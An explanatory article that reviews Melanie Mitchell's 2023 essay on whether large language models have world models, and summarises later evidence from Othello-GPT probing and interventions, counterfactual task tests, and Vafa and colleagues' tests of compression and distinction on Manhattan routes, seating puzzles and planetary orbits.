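# Melanie Mitchell's "AI's challenge of understanding the world" and the evidence on world models in language models

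## What Mitchell argued in 2023

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published *AI's challenge of understanding the world* in the Expert Voices column of *Science* on 10 November 2023. In this short essay, she asked whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have internal models of the world or rely only on statistical patterns in text. She concluded that researchers had found real internal models only in very simple artificial settings, and that the larger claims people were making went far beyond that evidence.

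An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in some experiments, moves in a game. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions, but during the main stage of training nobody tells it what the words refer to.

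### Stop signs, rulers and mental models

Mitchell begins with a Tesla owner who wrote on Twitter that his car, while driving itself, kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. He then noticed a billboard there with a picture of a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The vision system had correctly recognised the sign, but not that it was part of a billboard. Mitchell also cites translation software that misinterprets meaning in high-stakes situations, vision networks that fail on objects in unusual conditions, and medical systems that learn the wrong thing from their data.

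Mitchell described the medical case more fully in a February 2025 blog post, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Researchers had trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs similar to its training photographs, but the researchers noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. In their collection, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions, so the ruler was a useful clue. But the ruler had nothing to do with cancer, and a clinic that photographed lesions differently would have got bad diagnoses.

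Computer scientists call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that gives right answers on familiar data without capturing what the task is about. Language models use shortcuts too. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe a test in which a model reads an argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans. The researchers who reported that score also found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to reveal the answer. When they rebuilt the test without those clues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

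Mitchell argues that the Tesla and the lesion classifier lack the mental models that cognitive scientists attribute to people. These models represent the physical and social world, including the causes of events as well as the correlations between them. A driver with such models knows that somebody paid for the billboard and that the sheriff pictured on it is not directing traffic. People use their mental models to simulate the results of an action, plan in unfamiliar situations, revise their beliefs, and imagine counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the driver had not braked in time. They also have models of themselves, which let them explain their decisions.

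Researchers had tried for decades to give machines world models, by programming them in or by building systems that learn them, with some success in video games and robot control. But nobody programs a world model into LLMs or explicitly trains them to build one. If they have one, it emerged as a by-product of predicting tokens.

### The dispute over what text can teach

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked natural language processing researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

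Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, made the case for world models in a March 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes at length, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). A system that predicts text well can also store it compactly. A token that the system gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to record, while a token that it gave 1/1,024 takes ten. Sutskever argued that to compress text really well, a network has to extract its hidden regularities, which come from the process that produced the text, people living in the world and writing about it. He therefore called text "a projection of the world" and argued that as a network predicts text more accurately, it recovers the world behind it in more detail, including people's hopes and motivations.

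He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and begins to name the culprit. To predict the next word, the culprit's name, a reader has to have followed the plot. He also argued that a network that had processed only text could still place red closer to orange than to blue, because visual facts gradually get into what people write.

This is a good argument that a world model would help a network predict, but a weaker argument that training produces such a model, because a large enough stock of shortcuts might predict nearly as well. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that models of this size can encode so many correlations that almost any test may contain some that lead to the right answers without humanlike understanding. Sutskever has since become more guarded about what training achieves. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he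 still described the training text as the world projected by people, but said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The opposite view in Mitchell's essay comes from the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), they argue that the problem is language itself. Language is one of several ways to represent things. It suits discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them, but is poorly suited to irregular shapes, motion or the movements needed to surf a wave. It also carries little information on its own. To tell whether "the box was in the pen" refers to a writing instrument or a playpen, a listener needs knowledge shared with the speaker, most of it gained by seeing and handling things. A system trained only on language gets a shallow part of human knowledge and lacks the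 background that makes words useful. Browning and LeCun grant that such a system has "some genuine understanding", enough to explain a joke or solve a word problem, but they expect that understanding to remain shallow however long the training lasts.

Some of their supporting evidence was soon outdated. They wrote that LLMs had the memory of roughly a paragraph, but two years later the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, in the talk *Language Models as World Models* (2024), described conversations that stayed mostly coherent for hours. Their conclusion also covers only systems trained on language alone, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, already took in images. The core of the argument doesn't depend on either point, and it has support from cognitive science. Tenenbaum (2026) cites brain-imaging studies in which language is separate from the systems that do other kinds of thinking. LeCun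 has kept to his position, and in April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that LLMs manipulate language and so fool people into thinking they are smart, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

His main disagreement with Sutskever is over whether the missing knowledge is absent from text or merely scarce in it. Sutskever thinks it is scarce, and spoke of an "exchange rate" between words and images. In his view, a person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and badly needs eyes, while a network that gets trillions of words can learn from text much of what people learn by seeing.

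Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, was more concerned with what an LLM does with text than with what the text contains. In a September 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM*, to which Mitchell's essay links, he called this process "approximate retrieval". The revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), explains that an LLM doesn't return a stored record exactly, as a database does, but rebuilds a likely answer word by word, mixing and matching. It can therefore produce text that nobody has written before, and it can also get a memorised fact wrong.

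Kambhampati's evidence came from planning problems such as Blocks World, in which the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one move at a time. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems. His group then disguised the names of the objects and actions but left the logic of the problems unchanged. This makes no difference to ordinary planning software, which works only on the logic, but GPT-4's performance collapsed, as one would expect if it had been relying on resemblances to problems in its training text. Kambhampati concluded that LLMs offer guesses, often good ones, that something else has to check. He based this on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so applying it to later models is a prediction. He did not deny that LLMs hold knowledge about how things work, and he proposed extracting approximate models of a domain from them, having people correct these models, and giving the corrected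 versions to planning software.

Mitchell does not fully adopt any of these positions. She leans towards the doubters, citing LLMs' tendency to make up answers and recent studies in which they became unreliable on problems unlike their training data. But she calls Sutskever's hypothesis "provocative" and asks what evidence there is for it. She and Krakauer had also raised the possibility earlier that correlations on a vast enough scale might do everything understanding does, in which case the word "shortcut" would no longer make sense.

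### The chasm, and how to cross it

The best evidence Mitchell found for Sutskever's view was Othello-GPT, a small network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed a usable internal record of the board. Other groups found similar results for colours, spatial directions and simple text-adventure games. Mitchell called the Othello work "a fascinating proof of principle", but she saw "a chasm" between such tiny worlds and the claim that ChatGPT had learned rich, usable models of the real world and the people in it.

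Even within Othello, she argued, tracking the pieces is a small part of what a humanlike model would do. Such a model would also:

- encode the rules of the game;
- support reasoning about strategy;
- cope with moves quite different from those in its training;
- adapt flexibly to new variations of the game;
- help the system to explain its knowledge and decisions to others.

The list is demanding, and a slightly unfair test of Othello-GPT. The model learned from games of random legal moves, so it had no reason to pick up strategy, and it can only output squares on the board, so it could not explain anything. The demands about unfamiliar moves and new variants are the useful ones, because shortcuts fitted to ordinary games should fail there and a model of the game should not. Experimenters can run this comparison on an LLM as easily as on a toy network.

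Mitchell left open whether existing methods would eventually be enough. She named four directions to pursue if they are not: combining language models with symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic), new ideas from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine faculties such as memory and planning in one system), and embodied experience (learning by acting in physical surroundings). She described each in a few words and did not argue that any of them would work. She ended by calling for better scientific tools to find out how AI systems understand whatever they do understand.

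### What counts as a world model

The essay does not define "world model". Mitchell describes what human mental models do but not how much of this a machine must do to have a world model, and she is just as imprecise about "understanding". She was not alone in this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about. Andrew Ng, in *Does AI Understand the World?*, says that LLMs understand the world to some extent but admits that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. Companies now also sell "world models" in a different sense. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) applies the term to products such as systems that generate video scenes.

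In her February 2025 post, Mitchell defined world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causal structure and yield predictions. She then borrowed a scale from Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. He illustrates the scale with the solar system.

| Model | A question it can answer | A question that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
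| Look-up table: a fixed list of stored answers | Any question on the list | Any question not on the list |
| Map: a static picture | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | If Mercury and Earth are aligned at noon today, where will they be relative to each other at noon tomorrow? |
| Orrery: a clockwork model with a crank | When will the planets next line up? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
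| Simulator: a computation of the gravity between all the bodies | The 5% question, and other "what if" questions about orbits | Questions about anything outside the physics it includes |

The 5% question shows how the last two rows differ. An orrery's gears fix the length of Earth's year at 365 days. That number is a consequence of gravity, but the orrery has no representation of gravity to work from when the Sun changes. A simulator includes the law of gravity, so it can calculate the effect. If the extra mass appeared all at once, Newton's equations would put Earth on a slightly oval orbit, about 4.5% shorter along its longest diameter than the present near-circle, and the year would drop to about 332 days. A simulator takes more effort to use, however. A map can be read at a glance, whereas the user of a simulator has to specify the starting conditions and run a long calculation. Andreas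 counts this outside work as part of the comparison, and Mitchell notes that it raises a puzzle, because if a brain or a network contains a model, something inside it has to act as the user.

For the map level, Li and colleagues offer an exact criterion. Write *w* for a state of the world, α(*w*) for the data a network receives about it, and *f*₁ for the first part of the network's computation, which turns the data into activations, the numbers inside the network. Let φ(*w*) be a simplified description of the world. The network contains a world model if some function *g* recovers that description from the activations:

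*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

In their example, the world is a living room, the data are a robot vacuum cleaner's camera images, and φ gives the robot's state on a floor plan. Both *g* and φ must be simple, since a sufficiently elaborate *g* could work out the robot's state itself. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can recover the floor plan directly from the camera images. On this view, correct behaviour is not enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table, but saying that it had a model of the game would be unhelpful.

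In August 2024, Andreas put LLMs "somewhere between maps and orreries", perhaps higher when they have tools or room to write out intermediate steps. Six months later, Mitchell placed them similarly. She likened the geography researchers can recover from word statistics to a map, and the tracking of who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators. Sutskever's claim about human hopes and motivations implies something closer to a simulator. Othello-GPT's record of the board is closer to an orrery, since it updates with each move under one fixed set of rules. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggests playing the same game on a ten-by-ten board, a change that would be hard for it to handle.

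## Evidence from inside the networks

Othello-GPT became the best-known test of Sutskever's idea because its world is small enough to check completely. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so someone reading a list of the moves can see which squares are occupied but would have to replay the game to find out who holds them now.

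### Reading the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It processed the moves in eight successive stages, called layers, and its activations for a given move at each layer were 512 numbers. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

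To see whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, which left out a quarter of all possible games. The new copy predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen, so memorised sequences can't explain the result. The test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

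The researchers then looked for the board inside the network, using probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. The simplest kind is linear. If *x* is the list of activations, a linear probe has one list of weights *w* for each possible answer, and it calculates

score = *w* · *x*

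by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score wins. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, did far better. At the best layer they got 1.7% wrong, against 26.2% on an untrained network.

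In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains why this left her unimpressed. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to replay the game from that list and report the right board, even though the network itself hadn't computed it. The comparison with an untrained network partly answers this objection, because the same kind of probe did badly on that network's activations, which also carry some information about the moves. But training might have made the moves easier to read without producing a representation of the board.

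### Changing the board

Interventions, or deliberate changes to a network's activations, are a better answer. The researchers paused Othello-GPT partway through its computation, picked one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original disc. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed ten moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

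On 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the intervention, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the same altered boards. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the intervention cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. If the board existed only in the probe's calculations, we would not expect the network's moves to change with it. The results on unreachable positions are especially convincing because no training game could have contained those positions.

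Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The activations that represent black on one turn therefore represent white on the next, and no single set of probe weights can identify black on both. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" labels got about 99.5% of squares right.

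This also made interventions much simpler. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", the researchers added a single vector to the activations at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

Here *d* is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, and α sets the size of the push. The average number of errors, measured against the altered board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the more elaborate method.

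Mitchell's 2023 essay does not link to this paper, but in 2025 she wrote that it had made her rethink her position. She and some collaborators had tried to disprove its claims and failed. The result largely meets the criterion for a learned world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed. The colours on the board count as learned, but the empty squares don't, because a linear function can identify them directly from the moves.

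### A bag of heuristics

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its record of the board still changed its predictions late in the game. These were early signs that the network was using both the board and some quicker method.

In mid-2024, students in Nanda's training programme published an interim report on how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. Their best guess was that it adds up many narrow rules rather than following one compact procedure. Each rule covers a few squares and is only partly reliable, but the total is nearly always right. They called this a bag of heuristics.

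One of the network's rules concerns A4, B4, C4 and D4, which form a line running inwards from the edge. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who has just moved. This is a reasonable guess, because a disc placed on the edge often captures its neighbours. But the rule does not depend on the colour of the discs already there. If A4 was legal because of a capture in another direction, B4 may still belong to the other player, and the rule marks it wrongly. In such cases the right answer appears only in later layers.

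The students also studied how the network gets from the state of the board to the legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of discs make some move legal. For 75.2% of these, the students found a neuron (a single unit of the network) that detected the arrangement with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines the share of targets a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Each of these neurons promoted or suppressed one particular move. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which is useful because some moves, such as those to a corner, are impossible early in the game.

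Readers of the report replied that a bag of heuristics may be a sensible design for a network like this. Replaying a game one move at a time can take up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't finish a board, save it and update it on the next move, because a late layer completes the board too late for the early layers working on the next move to use it. The network therefore has to run many checks at the same time. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks, and someone who saw only those checks might not recognise the algorithm behind them.

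This is a good reply to the suggestion that local rules show a failure to learn, but it leaves open whether the rules have a short common description. The collection amounts to a parallel algorithm if the network applies essentially the same rule all over the board, but is closer to a very large look-up table if the rules differ haphazardly from square to square. The students could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the rules. In either case, rules about particular squares would not carry over to a larger board.

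In February 2025, Mitchell accepted that Othello-GPT's record of the board is causal and relevant to its task, but thought nobody had shown that it is abstract or efficient to use. If the students were right, she wrote, it resembles Ptolemy's astronomy more than a modern orrery. Ptolemy's system predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. She concluded that claims of abstract world models in LLMs in general "are not yet supported by strong evidence". She guessed that people need compact models because they have little working memory, limited energy and a changing environment, whereas a large network has room for enormous numbers of specific rules.

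### From Othello to language

Larger models can learn Othello too. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters each. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%. Earlier training on language did not reliably help and often made the results worse.

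The researchers also tested whether the models represented games in similar ways. They learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the results matched. On random games, similarity ranged from 74% to 93%, which they took as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. That seems too generous, because the models compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on random games. Two models that had merely stored the moves in similar ways might also match well.

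The other studies Mitchell cited in 2023 used models trained on ordinary text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared activations for colour words in BERT and two similar models with a standard map of colours, on which colours that look more different to people are farther apart. A linear mapping from BERT's activations predicted positions on the map well, scoring up to 0.76 after subtracting the same method's score with shuffled colours. This supports Sutskever's claim that text contains information about how colours look. But simple counts of which words appear near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of that information is available without a sophisticated model.

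In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) studied spatial directions as well as colours by giving models examples in a prompt. A model might learn what "left" means in a simple grid world and then have to apply "right", according to *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023). The largest model managed several concepts that the examples had not covered. This is evidence that it had learned how the concepts relate to each other, but it comes from the model's answers, not its activations.

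The text-adventure study is closer to the Othello work. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used stories in which events have unstated consequences. If a player takes the only key from a chest, the chest is empty, although no sentence says so. They studied T5, a model trained on web text and then on these games. A probe of its activations recovered every relevant fact about 96.9% of the objects, and the complete state of the game 53.8% of the time. The figures were at most 81% and 14% for networks with no earlier training on ordinary text. The researchers could also change the models' output in predictable ways by altering these representations.

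The results were weaker in a second setting, where people poured and mixed coloured liquids: the probe recovered only 14.3% of complete states. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports contrary results from a test based on a model's predictions, and warns that a model may not use the information that a probe can extract from it.

### Inside full-size models

A more recent study suggests that larger language models often don't keep a running record. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about seven boxes. Each text listed the boxes' contents, described objects being put in, removed or moved, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The models included CodeLlama, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion.

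If a model updates a representation of the boxes as it reads, its activations at the end of the text should encode where everything is. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict which box held each object, and another to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the last sentence. In CodeLlama, the first set reached less than 30% accuracy on objects the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12%. The second reached nearly 90%, where chance was 50%. The model apparently gathers the relevant information from the whole text at once, after the last sentence specifies a box.

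The researchers also found that when a text says to remove an object, the model attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object without properly tying it to a box. This works on the usual test, where each object appears in only one box, but it should fail when the box matters, so the researchers wrote new problems. In one, a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, which has no hat. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama dropped it 84% of the time and Llama 49%. Erasing the tag from the activations brought the hat back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

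Llama did better on some of the other problems. When a text described an object being removed and later put in another box, CodeLlama lost track of the object 62% of the time and Llama only 1% of the time. The shortcut is real, but its effects vary with the model and the problem. Both models are much less capable than the best current systems, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

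These findings are compatible with the Othello results. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had little need to track the boxes because every object's name appears in the text, where the models can look it up. An Othello transcript doesn't include the discs' colours, so the network has to compute them. A difference in architecture may explain the contrast with the text-adventure study. T5's encoder, the part the researchers probed, can use later sentences when it processes earlier ones, whereas CodeLlama and Llama process text strictly from left to right.

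Whether a model uses an internal representation can also depend on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to infer the layout of a small network of connected points from observations in the prompt, then perform a different task on that network. The researchers used probes to find a representation of the layout and interventions to test whether it affected the answers. They report that a few worked examples in the prompt led models to use the representation.

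Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we should expect such mixed results. They describe an LLM as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to representations and procedures that deserve to count as understanding. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at around 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that its last digit is 5, which together give 95. Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum activation, the model claimed to be the bridge.

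Networks can also find a compact method. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where counting starts again from zero after 112. It first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to solve new sums almost perfectly. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation. The network made this change only when training penalised large internal weights, which fits Mitchell's guess that constraints encourage abstraction.

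On this view, heuristics in a model don't rule out understanding, and the model may not rely on a good mechanism even if it has one. Beckmann and Queloz cite work on syllogisms in which researchers found a mechanism that handled the logic correctly. Other mechanisms responded to whether the statements sounded plausible and could overwhelm it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises.

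## Evidence from changing the task

A system can score well on familiar problems by using either a shortcut or a world model, but changing the task should reveal which one it uses. One example is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 the same digits add up to 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. Someone who understands carrying can work this out, but a system that has only stored many base-10 sums will tend to answer 62. Tests like this need only a system's answers, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose activations they can't inspect.

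### Unusual rules and improbable answers

Mitchell's 2023 essay cites two such studies, both of GPT-4. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a usual assumption in each of 11 tasks. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly every time in base 10, but only 23.4% of the time in base 9. Telling it to think step by step raised the base 9 figure to 38.6%. It had mostly understood the instruction, because it could name the number that follows a given number in base 9 in 90% of cases. In chess, the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4 could always state where the pieces now started, but even with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy on the legality question fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

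Difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern, though the altered tasks may be harder and people may slow down on them too. On addition without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. It also had some general ability to add, since 16 worked examples brought it to 88.4% in base 9, against 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

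In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the rule of a task the same and varied how probable the right answer was as a piece of text. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Its accuracy also varied with the size of the shift. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, both common in online text, but only 2% with a shift of two. Its mistakes were often fluent. For one message with a shift of 12, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

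The effect was weaker but still present a year later, when the same researchers tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had mostly disappeared. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, whereas o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. The gap returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The effect therefore survived one major change in training, but the best systems in late 2026 are far stronger than o1-preview and may not show it.

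*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports a different weakness in two later reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B. Both were nearly perfect at working out what code would do after a specified change. But they got fewer than half the answers right when they had to infer hidden circumstances from an outcome and then work out what would have happened if something had been different. This second task is close to the "what if" questions that call for a simulator on Andreas's scale.

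### Compression and distinction

Altered tasks can reveal a shortcut, but they don't measure how much of a world a network has captured. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests that measure this. They apply to worlds that researchers can describe completely as a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. In Othello, for example, a state is a position on the board, and each legal move leads to another state.

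The usual test is to check whether a network's next move is legal. If a network always identified exactly the legal moves, it would have captured the rules in full. But a network that is nearly always right may have captured almost nothing. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4 that has seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows. Players take turns dropping discs into columns until the whole board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is

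(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

The test fails because different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. Suppose the first column has room for 10 more discs on one board and 20 on another. Nothing distinguishes the boards until somebody tries to drop an eleventh disc there. The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations and measured two things:

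- **Compression:** when two sequences lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** when two sequences lead to different states, the network should accept different continuations, and the differences should match those in the real world.

In most of the experiments, a network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. A perfect score on either measure is 1. The random Connect-4 program gets a perfect score on compression because it treats every board alike, but it never identifies a continuation that is legal on one board and illegal on another.

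### Driving through Manhattan

The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. The researchers turned each trip into a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", then trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections. On pairs it had not seen, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time. By the standards of the early Othello work, these results would show that the network had learned the map.

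The network's compression score was 0.10. When two routes to the same destination had reached the same intersection, it usually accepted some continuation after one route that it rejected after the other. The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. They ran the same tests on a network trained on random walks through the city.

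| Measure | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: share of real differences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each step | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |
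| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The 69% understates the effect of detours. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would affect only about a third of trips. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

The low distinction score is weaker evidence against the network having an accurate map. A network trained on shortest routes learns to give roundabout turns a low probability even when they are legal. The test counts those turns as rejected, so the network could score lower even with a perfect map. The detour test avoids this problem because it counts any valid route to the destination as a success.

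The random-walk network was also about 17 times larger than the shortest-route network and learned from about 39 times as much data. But size does not seem to explain its better results, because a third network of the same size did poorly. That network learned from 14 times as much data as the shortest-route one, but only from approximately shortest routes, varied to imitate traffic. It scored 0.05 on compression, and with a 1% chance of detours, only 52% of its routes were valid. Random walks probably helped because they include streets and turns that efficient drivers avoid.

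Even the random-walk network did not have a coherent map. When the researchers reconstructed the streets that its routes implied, they got roads that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other roads. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added random errors to genuine routes at the same rate as the network's. The map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

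### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested two networks from the original Othello-GPT study. The one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. This result supports the evidence from probes and interventions, because the new tests used only the network's predictions. The other network, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 on compression. Both produced legal games when the researchers didn't interfere. When the researchers gave each move a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, 97% of the first network's games remained legal, compared with only 5% of the second's.

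So a failure of this kind is evidence about one network and its training data. A network trained on different examples from the same world may pass. Strong players and efficient drivers keep to a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can learn to imitate them without learning much about the rest. Much of the text that LLMs learn from also comes from people acting sensibly, though it includes a good deal of discussion of mistakes and alternatives.

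The researchers then gave LLMs puzzles about three people in three seats. The clues "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53, from a version of Qwen 1.5.

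These compression scores are strict because the researchers tried five further statements for each pair of clue sets and counted a single inconsistent judgement as a failure. If the judgements were independent, GPT-4 would score 0.21 by being inconsistent on about 27% of statements. That is still a lot for such a small puzzle, and it shows that a model can find the answer without consistently tracking the possibilities along the way. However, all eight models date from 2023 or 2024.

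### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A world model should also help a network learn related tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, but Newton found the law behind them and could apply it to other problems. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

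They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily. Instead, its predictions for our own solar system were poor, even after it had seen the true force at 1% of the points. The researchers next trained it on thousands of systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple prediction method, the software recovered Newton's law all five times.

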